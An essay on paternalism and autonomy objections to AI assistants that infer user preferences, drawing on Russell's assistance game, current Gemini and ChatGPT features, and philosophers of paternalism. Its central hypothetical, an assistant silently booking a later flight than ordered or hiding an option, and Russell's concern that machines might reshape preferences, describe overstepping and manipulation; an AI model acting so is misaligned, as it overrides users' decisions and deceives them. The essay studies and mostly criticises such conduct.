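# Paternalism and autonomy objections to AI assistants that infer human preferences

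## How assistants come to act on estimates of what people want

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and carries out tasks for the person who makes them: answering mail, planning a trip, buying a ticket. Many assistants now also estimate what that person wants from her words, choices, records and behaviour. This is preference inference, and it has drawn two families of objection. One is that the assistant may be paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with the user's choice, or puts its own judgment in place of hers, without her consent and for her own good. The other concerns her autonomy, which is her governing of her own life by reasons and values she accepts as hers. (Engineers also use "autonomy" for a machine's independence from its operator. The objections are about the user's.)

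Engineers had good reasons for turning to preference inference, and the objections are hard to judge without them.

### Why instructions fall short

People rarely state everything they want when they ask for something. The philosopher Shannon Vallor gave an example in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*. You ask an assistant to book a restaurant for your anniversary, and your main condition is that it be quiet. The assistant reserves a table somewhere you like, then makes 50 more reservations under false names so that the other tables stay empty. This meets your condition but cheats the restaurant and everyone else who wanted to eat there. You didn't rule it out because it never occurred to you.

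Adding conditions to the list helps less than programmers might hope, because the list stays incomplete. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that people asked what they want from a self-driving car will say "collision avoidance". But a car designed only to avoid collisions drives too slowly and brakes until its passengers feel sick. Sadigh has often sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind.

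The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks his field defines its task wrongly. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. That works for chess or Go, where the objective is easy to state in full. Outside such games, Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, sees very little chance of stating our objectives completely and correctly. He argues that mistakes and omissions become more dangerous as machines become more capable, because a more capable machine will find more ways to reach the stated goal at the expense of whatever we left out.

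The alternative is to have the machine learn the objective. Russell began developing one method, inverse reinforcement learning, in 1998. It works back from someone's behaviour to the reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. The evidence for the inverse method is often ambiguous at first. A robot at the University of Texas at Austin watched a person put a fork to the left of a plate, but needed a few more demonstrations to determine whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table.

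### Three things "preference" can mean

A stated preference is what a person says she wants, including a direct order. In a typical case, a user tells Google's Gemini assistant to remember that she prefers window seats. The example comes from *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), which announced a feature that connects Gemini to a user's other Google accounts.

A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want. Woodward, a Google vice president, gives an example in which the inference fails. Gemini infers that you love golf from hundreds of photographs of you at a golf course, but you were there because you love your son. You did choose to go, but that choice is consistent with more than one preference.

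An informed preference is what a person would want if she knew more and reasoned without error. Suppose a diner orders a soup without knowing that it contains peanuts, which she is allergic to. Her words and her choice both suggest that she wants the soup, but her informed preference is for a dish she can safely eat. Errors of reasoning can also make people's choices differ from their informed preferences. Russell points out that a machine that assumes people are perfectly rational might watch someone lose at chess and conclude that the player wanted to lose. To avoid such conclusions, the machine needs some account of how people think and the errors they make.

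An assistant can record a person's orders and count their purchases, but it has no comparable record of what they would want under better conditions. It has to infer this from a theory of what they value and a theory of how they go wrong, and either theory can be mistaken.

### Russell's principles and the assistance game

Russell's proposal for building machines around preferences comes from his book *Human Compatible* (2019). As Quanta Magazine sets them out, its three principles are, in substance:

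1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preferences" broadly, to mean preferences about how the whole future might go, of which the task at hand is a small part.

The uncertainty in the second principle matters when a machine can learn more about what people want. If it could never learn more, it could average over all the objectives people might have and pursue the average as a fixed goal, as in the standard model. Russell argues that this shortcut fails once more evidence is available, because the machine may then do better to watch, wait or ask before it acts.

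Under Russell's third principle, behaviour includes choices, inaction, requests, permissions and commands, and even the objects and institutions people have made. The inclusion of commands matters because it makes an order evidence about the machine's goal, whereas in the standard model an order can simply set the goal. That evidence is probably strong, but other evidence can in principle outweigh it. Russell does not offer this as a licence to disobey, and he expects the uncertain machine to defer to human control in general. But his principles leave disobedience logically possible, and much of the argument about paternalism concerns that possibility.

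Russell and his colleagues turned the principles into a formal model in 2016. They first called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but it is now usually called the assistance game. In the simplest version, a human and a robot share one payoff, which is how well things go by the human's preferences. Only the human knows those preferences. The robot starts with a range of guesses about them, some more probable than others, and revises these each time she does or says something. It then acts on its current guesses, she responds, and the process repeats.

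Unlike in plain inverse reinforcement learning, the human knows the robot is there. She may deliberately teach it, as a cook might do a step slowly for an apprentice, and the robot can allow for this when it interprets her actions. She can also tell it what she wants, since statements and orders are also actions in the game.

Researchers have proved several reassuring things about such robots. On certain assumptions about its initial guesses, a robot that solves the game leaves the human no worse off, in expectation, than having no robot. It generally avoids disturbing things when it does not know how much she values them. In the best-known result, the off-switch game, a robot unsure of her preferences has no incentive to stop her from switching it off, and usually has a reason to let her decide. Most people, most of the time, reason imperfectly or do not know their own preferences, and other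 versions of the game allow for this.

### What current assistants infer from, and what they do unasked

The assistants on sale in 2026 do not appear to be assistance games in this strict sense. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), the fullest public account of Google's system, describes a language model that searches a user's data and reasons over what it finds, but does not mention a probability distribution over the user's preferences. The system does infer preferences, though, and has plenty of data to infer them from.

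If you ask Gemini for restaurants near your hotel on a coming trip, it can, with your permission, look up your hotel booking and flight arrival time and infer what you like from your past restaurant reservations. It can also use your photos, earlier chats, searches and YouTube history. The feature is off by default, and users choose which accounts to connect. According to Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026), the company expanded the feature in the United States in March 2026 across the Gemini app, AI Mode in Search and the version of Gemini built into Chrome.

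ChatGPT works from similar material. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) adds calendars and, for users in the United States, financial accounts. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" compiles memory from many conversations, so the user need not decide what goes into it. She can review and correct a summary, but OpenAI warns that the summary may be incomplete and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. She therefore cannot always check the evidence behind an estimate of what she wants.

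These estimates go wrong in ordinary ways. Google is fairly frank about this, and Venkatachary lists several examples. The model suggests more concerts because of a receipt for heavy metal tickets, but the user bought them as a birthday present for her brother. It recommends the sequel to a book she returned the day after buying it, or an anniversary dinner with a partner she has since left. Sometimes it overlooks a plain correction, suggesting a steakhouse a week after a user says she doesn't usually eat steak. Google doesn't say how often these errors happen.

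A wrong guess in a restaurant recommendation does little harm, because the user can ignore it. A wrong guess matters more when the assistant acts on it, and companies now promote their assistants' readiness to act unprompted. The OpenAI executive Fidji Simo makes a fairness argument for this in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*. Simo argues that rich people have always had human assistants who know their preferences and anticipate their needs, and that software could give everyone else the same.

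Some of this help is only advice. With the user's consent, ChatGPT can read her mail and calendar in the background and, according to OpenAI, suggest places to eat in a city she is about to visit. Other products also act for the user. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. The user gives her dot a goal and defines what it may do on its own. OpenAI says that since late October dots have begun texting some users with updates they did not ask for. Two rival agents, Meta's Muse and one from a startup called Instinct, also work proactively. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* reports that Instinct's agent already checks people in for flights and arranges dinners with their friends.

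Users can partly decide how much an agent may do without asking. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from "Always ask", under which ChatGPT checks with the user before reading from a connected app, to "Allow all actions", under which it performs any supported action without asking. Purchases are more tightly controlled. OpenAI launched a payment feature for dots in November 2026, and Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the user must approve each purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*, OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits they set, so that the agent can handle transactions more independently.

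### The 6 a.m. flight

Suppose a user tells her assistant to book the 6 a.m. flight when there is another at 10 a.m. The assistant has access to her mail, calendar and past chats, which suggest that she regrets early flights. Its best estimate is that she would prefer the later one. It can book the 6 a.m. flight as instructed, ask her whether she is sure, or book the later flight without telling her.

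Her order is a stated preference for the 6 a.m. flight. Her past choices may well support that flight too, since a person who regrets early flights has presumably kept booking them. Her regret supports the 10 o'clock flight, as evidence about her informed preference, which is what she would choose if she kept in mind, while booking, how the last early start felt. This evidence is far from conclusive, because she may have a reason for leaving early this time that appears in none of her records.

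Current products don't quite allow the silent booking yet. OpenAI's approval step would interrupt it, and the airlines might block it, since Engadget names Delta and United among the companies that ban purchases by AI agents. The example therefore assumes an assistant with standing permission to book travel, which is roughly what pre-approved purchases would lead to.

There are three objections to an assistant that acts on estimates of what its user wants. The first is that it may override what she has said she wants, based on its estimate of what she really wants. The second is that it may steer or alter her preferences instead of serving them. The third is that she may lose agency if it makes her decisions for her, becoming less able to form her own intentions and carry them out.

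Russell raises versions of the last two himself. He notes that a machine built to satisfy people's preferences might gradually change those preferences, much as propaganda does, to make them easier to satisfy. He also worries that people will grow feeble as machines take over running things. The machines might offer to step back and let us do more ourselves, but exertion is tiring, and he suspects we would build machines slightly more helpful than is good for us.

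He remains committed to the approach, called "human-compatible" AI after his book. In this approach, a beneficial machine pursues our preferences while remaining unsure of them, and that uncertainty is meant to make it defer. "Human-centered" AI, a design movement whose leading advocate is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, instead aims for high automation together with high human control, and tests its designs by studying the people who use them. For the 6 a.m. order, a human-compatible designer would want to know how confident the assistant should be before it does anything other than obey or ask. A human-centered designer would start with what the user can see, change and undo before anyone charges her card.

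## What makes help paternalistic when it aims at the user's own wishes

Paternalism usually means imposing on someone an idea of her good that she doesn't share. In a standard case from Groll's *Paternalism and Rights* (2018), Fatima loves loud concerts and ignores her doctors' warning that without earplugs she may lose her hearing within a year. Her friend Rob therefore hides her car keys to keep her away from tonight's show. An assistant that changes its user's 6 a.m. flight to a 10 a.m. one seems to be doing something quite different. It has no stake in when she gets up and aims only to give her what she wants.

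But suppose Fatima cares about her hearing more than about any concert, and goes only because she underrates the damage. When Rob hides her keys, he serves her own goal but still overrides a decision she had made for herself. So an act can be paternalistic because of who decides, even when nobody disputes the aim. Philosophers disagree about what makes such an act paternalistic, and the answer affects which assistants the objection applies to.

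### Three accounts of paternalism

Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, gives three conditions. One party acts paternalistically towards another when:

1. the act (or omission) interferes with her liberty or autonomy;
2. she has not consented to it;
3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve her welfare, or in some way promote her interests, values or good.

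Because the last condition includes the word "values", promoting someone's own values is enough to meet it. This largely explains how help aimed at the user's own wishes can be paternalistic. The consent condition is also easier to meet than it looks, because the user need not have refused anything. If she doesn't know about the later booking, she hasn't consented to it.

Dworkin finds the interference condition the hardest to define. Force, lies and withholding information that a person has a right to are clear cases. But if a wife hides her own sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, it is hard to say whether she has limited his liberty. Van Oosterum notes that critics have attacked all three conditions, but that people still rely on them, or on refined versions, in most debates about paternalism.

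The silent flight change fits the conditions well, except that a program may not have beliefs or reasons in the sense Dworkin intends. The simplest solution is to consider the reasons of the company that built the assistant to act on its estimates for the user's benefit, since the company certainly has reasons. Those reasons must concern the user's good, so if the assistant prefers the 10 a.m. flight because the airline pays a commission, the change isn't paternalistic, though the user still has a complaint.

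On Seana Shiffrin's account, which Groll quotes in full, someone can act paternalistically without reducing anyone's liberty. A paternalist aims to affect another person, or something within that person's legitimate control, and substitutes her own judgment or agency for theirs. She does this on matters that concern that person's own interests or are properly theirs to control, because she regards her own judgment or agency on those matters as superior in some respect.

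Groll tests this kind of view with a second version of his story. Fatima needs Rob's car to get to the concert and will take it without asking, so Rob hides his own keys. He has every right to keep his car at home, yet many people would still call this paternalistic. Groll thinks it also wrongs her. He argues that a competent adult has a right to be the only person who acts solely for her own good, so anyone else who does so needs her authorisation. Gifts and surprise parties are permissible because the giver can normally presume that authorisation. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that refuses to book the early flight "for your sake". Even if the company has no duty to sell anyone a 6 a.m. ticket, the refusal may still be paternalistic.

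Shiffrin's account is the closest of the three to describing an assistant that overrides its user. Such an assistant judges its own estimate of what she wants to be a better guide than her order, and acts on the estimate. This applies only when the order and the estimate conflict. If she has said nothing about seats and the assistant picks an aisle seat because she usually does, it doesn't replace any judgment of hers, so inferring preferences is not paternalistic in itself.

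Jonathan Quong's *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) defines paternalism by its motive. The paternalist tries to benefit someone because he doubts her ability to make the right decision, even when she has the relevant information. Quong thinks this is presumptively wrong because it treats an adult as less than a free and equal citizen. On his account, whether changing the flight is paternalistic depends on the assistant's reason. If the assistant has just learned that the flight is likely to be cancelled, it can act on that news without judging the user's competence. If it switches flights because she never remembers how dreadful early starts are, it acts on a low estimate of her competence, which makes the change paternalistic in Quong's sense.

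There is a fairly strong reply to Quong. The low estimate might be true and well supported, and it is hard to see how acting on a justified belief could be wrong merely because of what the belief is about. Everyone misjudges their own interests sometimes, so thinking that a particular woman has done so this morning doesn't rank her below other people. But this reply only addresses the objection to the belief. It doesn't answer Shiffrin's complaint, because an assistant can think its user is making a mistake and still book the 6 a.m. flight.

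### Mistaken facts and mistaken aims

John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to walk onto an unsafe bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the man speaks only Japanese and nobody present can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then.

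Joel Feinberg was the best-known opponent of hard paternalism. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg rejected the doctrine that preventing harm to the person herself is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition. He accepted soft paternalism, which holds that others may step in to inform someone who is not acting fully voluntarily, but must respect the voluntary choice she then makes.

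Soft paternalism would let an assistant hold a booking for a minute while it checks that the user has noticed the departure time. It doesn't justify changing the booking without telling the user. The bystanders at the bridge grab the man because they can't talk to him, but an assistant can nearly always talk to its user.

Philosophers also distinguish interfering with a person's means from interfering with their ends. A "weak" paternalist will make a motorist who really prefers safety to convenience wear a seat belt, since going without one defeats the motorist's own purpose. Only a "strong" paternalist will force a helmet on a motorcyclist who knows the risk and prefers the wind in her hair. A weak paternalist may restrain a man who tries to jump from a window believing he will float down, but not one who jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important.

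An assistant that aims at informed preferences is meant to correct only how a user pursues her goals, but its data may not show whether a choice reflects a mistake or her goals themselves. Suppose she complained after each of her last three early flights. She may have misjudged how tired she would be, which is a factual mistake. Or she may have expected the tiredness, thought a whole day with her sister was worth it, and complained anyway. In that case, an assistant that "corrects" her next booking overrules her judgment about what matters, while its designers believe it has fixed a factual mistake.

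### Three accounts of autonomy

Dworkin's interference condition mentions autonomy, and philosophers understand autonomy in several ways.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict, for example, wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, but others used his idea to argue that a person is autonomous when she acts on desires she endorses on reflection. In Dworkin's version, autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's desires and accept or try to change them, without manipulation distorting the reflection.

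This account gives less reason to object to the overriding assistant than one might expect. Dworkin's encyclopedia entry notes that a lie about how to reach a goal makes a person less likely to reach it but leaves her capacity for reflective acceptance intact. Much the same is true of the silent flight change. If the user is ashamed of her habit of booking dawn flights, the assistant may even be serving the desire she endorses. But she probably also endorses her wish to make her own bookings, and an estimate of her preferences that omits that wish is a poor one.

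Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous person needs suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live on, who is not autonomous because his only choices are trivial ones, such as when to eat and when to sleep. A traveller who loses one flight out of several still has an adequate range of options, so Raz's account would not object on that ground. It would object to manipulating her, because manipulation damages her independence however many flights remain.

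Relational accounts start from the fact that people become and remain autonomous through their dealings with others. Depending on a helper is therefore not objectionable in itself, and a good helper may strengthen someone's confidence in her own judgment. Some relational theorists add that a person isn't autonomous while another party can overrule her at will. This would count against an assistant that could overrule its user, even if it never did. The worry is close to the one behind the political ideal of non-domination.

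### London and Heidari's model of assistance

In *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Alex John London and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari try to make some of these ideas exact. They build on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who assess people's lives by what they are really able to do and be. For example, owning a library card is not enough for someone who can't read or can't get to the library.

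In the model, a person has resources $x$ and personal characteristics $c$, and lives in social conditions $s$. A way of using the resources, $f$, turns all three into a list $b = f(x; s, c)$ of things she does and is, called functionings. Her freedom $Q$ is the set of all such lists within her reach. Her real freedom $Q^*$ includes only those that keep her above a minimum level of basic capabilities such as health, bodily integrity and practical reason.

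The model then includes two rankings of these options. The first, $v$, reflects her considered values, which express her informed idea of a good life and are close to "informed preferences". The second, $u$, covers any other preferences she may choose by, including a strong passing desire. Choosing by $u$ is harmless when she picks a pencil, but London and Heidari call it a breakdown in agency when the choice is momentous and $u$ differs from $v$.

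London and Heidari replace the assistance game's single payoff with a separate score for each option on each of the user's life goals, because they don't want to assume that she can trade every part of her life against every other. One option beats another only if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. Her maximal life plans, $M(Q, v)$, are the available options that no other available option beats. There are often several, and it is up to her to choose among them.

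Two conditions follow for any permissible interaction with her. It must not leave her with no way of living above the basic minimums, so $Q^*$ must not become empty. It must also respect her life plans. If $Q'$ is her freedom after the interaction, then

$$\forall b \in M(Q, v)\ \exists b' \in Q' : v(b') \succeq v(b).$$

In words: for each of her best options, she must still have one that is at least as good on every goal she has.

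The flight case is a small illustration of this life-plan condition, which the model applies to whole ways of living. Suppose the trip serves two goals, rest and time with her sister. The 6 a.m. flight scores 1 for rest and 3 for time, and the 10 a.m. flight scores 3 and 1, so neither is better for both goals. If the assistant removes the early flight, no remaining option scores at least 1 for rest and 3 for time, and the condition fails. Now suppose her sister works until the afternoon, so both flights score 1 for time. The later flight is then better for rest and equal for time, so removing the early one takes away nothing she values.

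Even then the silent change may be unjustified. London and Heidari illustrate their test with two friends talking on a subway platform. One wants the uptown train but, absorbed in the conversation, steps onto the downtown one. The other pulls him off by the hand. They hold that such paternalism towards a competent adult is justified when:

- the intervener knows what the person would choose if he were well informed and thinking carefully, given his own values;
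- the person doesn't know some fact that would lead him to choose that;
- there is no way in the circumstances to tell him, so that he can choose for himself;
- the burden of the intervention doesn't outweigh the risk of his missing the better option.

If any of these conditions fails, the paternalism is unjustified. Pulling a friend by the hand meets them, but injuring him or stopping the whole train would not. The flight change fails because the assistant could have sent a message instead. It may also fail the knowledge condition, since London and Heidari expect an intervener's certainty about someone else's values to be poorly calibrated and think such mistakes are likely to be common.

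They stress that they are not recommending paternalistic AI. Their examples of justified cases are mostly restrictions that people set up for themselves, such as software that blocks emails when the sender is drunk, or a filter that disconnects scam calls. Since the user has agreed in advance, these barely count as paternalism by Dworkin's conditions. A car that brakes by itself when the driver is distracted is a purer example of paternalism, because there may be no time to warn him. Their example of an unjustified case is someone who installs a monitoring system for an older relative, putting her safety first when she cares more about her privacy.

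The model takes the person's values and abilities as fixed at the time of the interaction, so an assistant that slowly changed her tastes or let her skills decay could still meet its standard. London and Heidari don't intend anyone to implement the model in code to automate compliance.

### Four cases

The accounts agree about the easy cases and come apart on the others. In the table, "yes" means that the act is paternalistic.

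| What the assistant does | Dworkin | Shiffrin | Quong | London and Heidari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a typo | No | No | No | No restriction on anything she values |
| Silently books the later flight | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the reason is doubt about her judgment | Unjustified, since it could have asked |
| Hides a flight she would regret | Depends on what she had a right to know | Yes | Yes, if the reason is doubt about her judgment | Unjustified, and probably deceptive |
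| Warns her, then obeys | No | No | Possibly, if she already knew | Respects her choice |

Correcting "Pariss" to "Paris" carries out the user's judgment, and Groll's presumption of authorisation covers it. But the presumption is weaker than it looks, because a similar correction would replace a choice she made on purpose if her friend spells his name "Jhon" or she is writing a poem in dialect. The assistant has to distinguish mistakes from deliberate spellings.

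Hiding an option is the hardest of the four cases. The user has asked about flights but given no order that the assistant could disobey. Under Dworkin's conditions, whether the omission is paternalistic depends on whether she had a right to the missing information. If she asked for the three best flights, leaving one out is part of the task, but if she asked what flights there are, the assistant has withheld information. London and Heidari would add that keeping someone unaware of an available option to get her to choose another is deception. Merely listing the 6 a.m. flight last would be a nudge, which raises separate problems.

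Warning a user about an early flight doesn't interfere with anything, so it isn't paternalistic on Dworkin's account, and she still makes the decision because the assistant then books the flight as she asked. Telling her that the airport train doesn't run before six gives her a new fact, but reminding her for the fourth time that she hates early mornings may express exactly the doubt about her competence that Quong objects to, even though she gets her flight.

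### The objection, premise by premise

The objection to overriding can now be stated as an argument:

1. A competent user gives the assistant an order on a matter that is hers to decide.
2. The assistant does something else, because it estimates that she would really prefer it.
3. She has not agreed to let the assistant correct her orders in this way. *(Contested.)*
4. The assistant has put another judgment in place of hers, for her own good. *(Contested.)*
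5. Doing this without her consent is paternalistic.
6. Paternalism towards a competent adult is wrong unless something justifies it. *(Contested.)*
7. Nothing justifies it here, because the assistant could have told her what it had found and let her choose. *(Contested.)*
8. So the assistant wrongs her, even if its estimate is correct.

The argument does not depend on the assistant being wrong about her. Better inference would make bad bookings rarer without answering it.

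Premise 3 fails if the user has told the assistant to overrule her whenever she tries to book anything before eight. It is less clear whether it fails when she has given only a general permission. A user who lets an assistant book travel without asking her has agreed to bookings, but we would need a further argument to show that she has agreed to bookings she told it not to make.

How much premise 6 matters depends on what makes paternalism wrong. In *Paternalism*, an essay that long predates his encyclopedia entry, Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill. One is utilitarian and supports only a presumption against interference. The other rests on the absolute value of free choice, though Dworkin thinks that even this allows some paternalism. Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, goes much further, arguing that people choose so irrationally, and so often defeat their own goals, that in many cases governments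 should stop them from acting on their decisions. Extending her argument to a company's software would take extra premises about accountability. By contrast, Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, defends the view that a person's own judgment should be decisive in particular situations.

Critics of premise 7 can point out that the cheap fare may disappear while the assistant waits for her to wake, and that an assistant that checks everything is hardly worth having. But if it can't reach her, it can still do what she said. To justify doing otherwise by London and Heidari's test, it would also have to know what she would choose and that she had missed some relevant fact.

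Defenders of preference inference will object most strongly to premise 4. They will say that if the estimate is accurate, the assistant has acted on the user's judgment, as shown by her whole record, rather than replaced it, and has set aside only the sentence she typed. That reply works only if a preference inferred from her record can have the same authority as one she has stated.

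## Whether an inferred preference carries the authority of a stated one

Suppose an assistant has read eight years of a user's mail and predicts her choices better than her husband can. She tells it to book the 6 a.m. flight, but it books the 10 a.m. one because it infers that she would prefer it. Defenders of preference inference would say that it still followed her judgment. This defence treats her instruction and her mail as the same kind of evidence about what she wants, differing only in amount.

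### Evidence and decision

A user's order gives the assistant evidence of what she wants, and it also decides a matter that she has the right to decide. Elections show that a choice can be binding even when it is poor evidence of a preference. Voters sometimes misread ballots or know little about the candidates, so a good enough poll might predict a voter's considered preference better than her ballot does. Officials still count the ballot rather than the poll's prediction, because she voted by marking the ballot.

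Under Russell's principles, an order is only evidence of what the user prefers, and stronger evidence can outweigh it. If the assistant's estimate is right in nine out of ten cases where it conflicts with an order, following the estimate serves the user's preferences better. If the order is also a decision, however, that accuracy is a strong reason to warn the user but doesn't give the assistant authority to book a flight other than the one she ordered.

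A defender might have the assistant count a user's desire to decide for herself among her preferences and override her only when the gain outweighs it. This captures part of what matters, but how much she minds being overruled doesn't determine whether the decision is hers. A tired user who hardly cares which flight she takes still has the right to choose until she gives it up, and her seeming tired doesn't entitle the assistant to choose for her. Someone who thinks rights matter only for their effects on people's well-being will reject this distinction and accept the weighing. Much of the dispute about premise 4 stems from this disagreement about why rights matter.

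### The man who orders crisps

Even as evidence of what a person wants, a record of his behaviour is less informative than defenders of inference assume. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observing behaviour alone is not enough to separate what a person wants from the errors he makes in pursuing it.

Take a man who orders crisps every night. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model he has a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation by how much he wants it. He also has a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all his reasoning, habits and biases. Together they produce his policy $\pi$, the complete list of what he does in every situation:

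$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The assistant observes only $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann make its task as easy as possible by assuming it knows $\pi$ perfectly, so that it can predict every order he will ever place. It still can't work back to $R$, because many pairs of planner and reward function give the same policy. Three of them are very simple:

| What he wants | How he chooses | How to help him |
|---|---|---|
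| Crisps (what he does scores 1, anything else 0) | He always takes the option with the highest score | Order the crisps |
| Anything but crisps (what he does scores −1, anything else 0) | He always takes the option with the lowest score | Stop the crisps |
| Nothing (every option scores 0) | He orders crisps from habit, whatever he wants | Nothing helps or harms him |

All three readings predict that he will choose crisps tonight, and they make the same predictions about what he will do if the price doubles or the shop runs out. Each is built from his complete policy, so further observation can't separate them. Researchers already knew that a perfectly rational person's behaviour can fit several reward functions, but observing such a person in enough different settings removes the ambiguity that matters. This doesn't work for ambiguity about a person's errors, which can remain no matter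 how much of their behaviour we observe.

More generally, for any reward function, some planner produces the man's behaviour, even if it is one that ignores what he wants. His record therefore cannot rule out any hypothesis about what he wants. A wrong guess can also lead to a much worse outcome. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

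Choosing the simplest explanation probably wouldn't rule out the two silly readings in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Each reading in the table needs a description of the man's policy plus a few lines of code. Every other explanation must also contain enough information to generate the policy, so the silly readings are about as short as an explanation can be. A sensible account, on which he likes crisps, wishes he ate fewer and gives in when he is tired, has to specify how strongly tiredness affects him and is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it. They do prove, for any reasonable programming language, that a sensible account is about as simple as its mirror image, in which the man wants the opposite and errs in the opposite direction, because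 converting one into the other takes only two minus signs.

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A machine can't derive these from observation alone and needs some of them built in.

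Many such assumptions are harmless. We can safely assume that people don't systematically seek what they like least, which rules out the second reading. It is harder for an assistant to tell a man who likes crisps from a man who likes them but wishes he didn't, and people disagree about such cases. A dietitian and a drinking companion, for example, will probably differ on which of his choices reflect his preferences and which are lapses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite, among other evidence, a comparison of American and Indian adults and children, who explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

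Asking the user whether he wants to cut down would help, but the assistant would still have to assume that he means what he says and that what he says in the morning outranks what he does at night. His answer is one more piece of behaviour, and people's reports of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that knowing how someone reasons might settle some cases. For example, a poker player who calls because her cards look strong presumably wants the money, while one who calls because she infers from her opponent's confidence that she will lose may want to flatter him. An assistant with access to a user's mail sees only a little of this reasoning.

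An estimate of what a user would "really" prefer depends on her record and on assumptions about which parts of it are mistakes, which weakens the case for letting the estimate override her order. Some of those assumptions come from the assistant's designers, and some from the people whose judgments it learned from in training. When the assistant overrides her, it acts partly on their view of what counts as a mistake. An assistant that treats her order as a decision may still have to infer what she meant, for example if she typed "Pariss", but it doesn't have to judge whether she was wrong to ask for it.

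An appendix to the same work applies the model to machines that override people. If a person is not fully rational, his own policy does not maximise $R$, so a machine that maximises only $R$ does better by taking over. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the "darker side" of an argument by Milli and colleagues that a robot serving people's preferences should not obey them blindly. Armstrong and Mindermann define an override as an action by the machine that leaves someone in a situation where his behaviour scores badly on $R$. Leaving him alone with his errors can therefore count as an override. They acknowledge that the model does not yet capture self-determination, so it cannot represent an order as a decision.

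### The inner rational agent

Economists met a version of this problem when experiments showed that people's choices depend on things that shouldn't matter. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of \$7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at \$3.12. In another, workers picked a free snack for the following week and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. In each case, at least one choice pattern looks irrational, but the data don't show which valuation or snack is the mistake.

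A common response is to work out what people would choose without their errors and treat that as what they want. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, appeal to the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. An assistant that aims at informed preferences does something close to this. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that the method models a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and assumes that removing the faults would reveal the inner agent's consistent preferences. They know of no psychological theory that supports this model.

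"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. It compares him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this need not tell him which is better overall. If his reasoning leaves the matter open, he can take whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference between cake and fruit for anyone to recover.

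Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns what a machine can find out, so the man may still have a definite preference about crisps. Infante and colleagues raise the possibility that sometimes a person has no such preference to find. A user torn between a long day with her sister and a night's sleep may have no settled preference until she picks a flight. If so, an assistant has no earlier preference against which to correct her order.

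The criticism doesn't apply to every case. Infante and colleagues accept that households want to pay less for the same electricity, so choosing the more expensive of two tariffs for an identical supply is reasonably clearly a mistake. An assistant can point this out without relying on a theory of the inner self.

The best reply is that correcting preferences doesn't require an inner agent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman describes a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets each one. We don't need to imagine a hidden reasoner inside her to say that she would choose fruit over cake if she were rational. *The Econ within or the Econ above* develops this reply by defining a person's corrected preferences as the ones they would have if their beliefs, intentions and preferences were consistent with each other and otherwise as close as possible to their current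 ones. The woman in Hausman's example intends to stay healthy, believes that this means choosing the fruit, and knows that the choice is up to her. Replacing her intention to take the cake with an intention to take the fruit makes her intentions and beliefs consistent.

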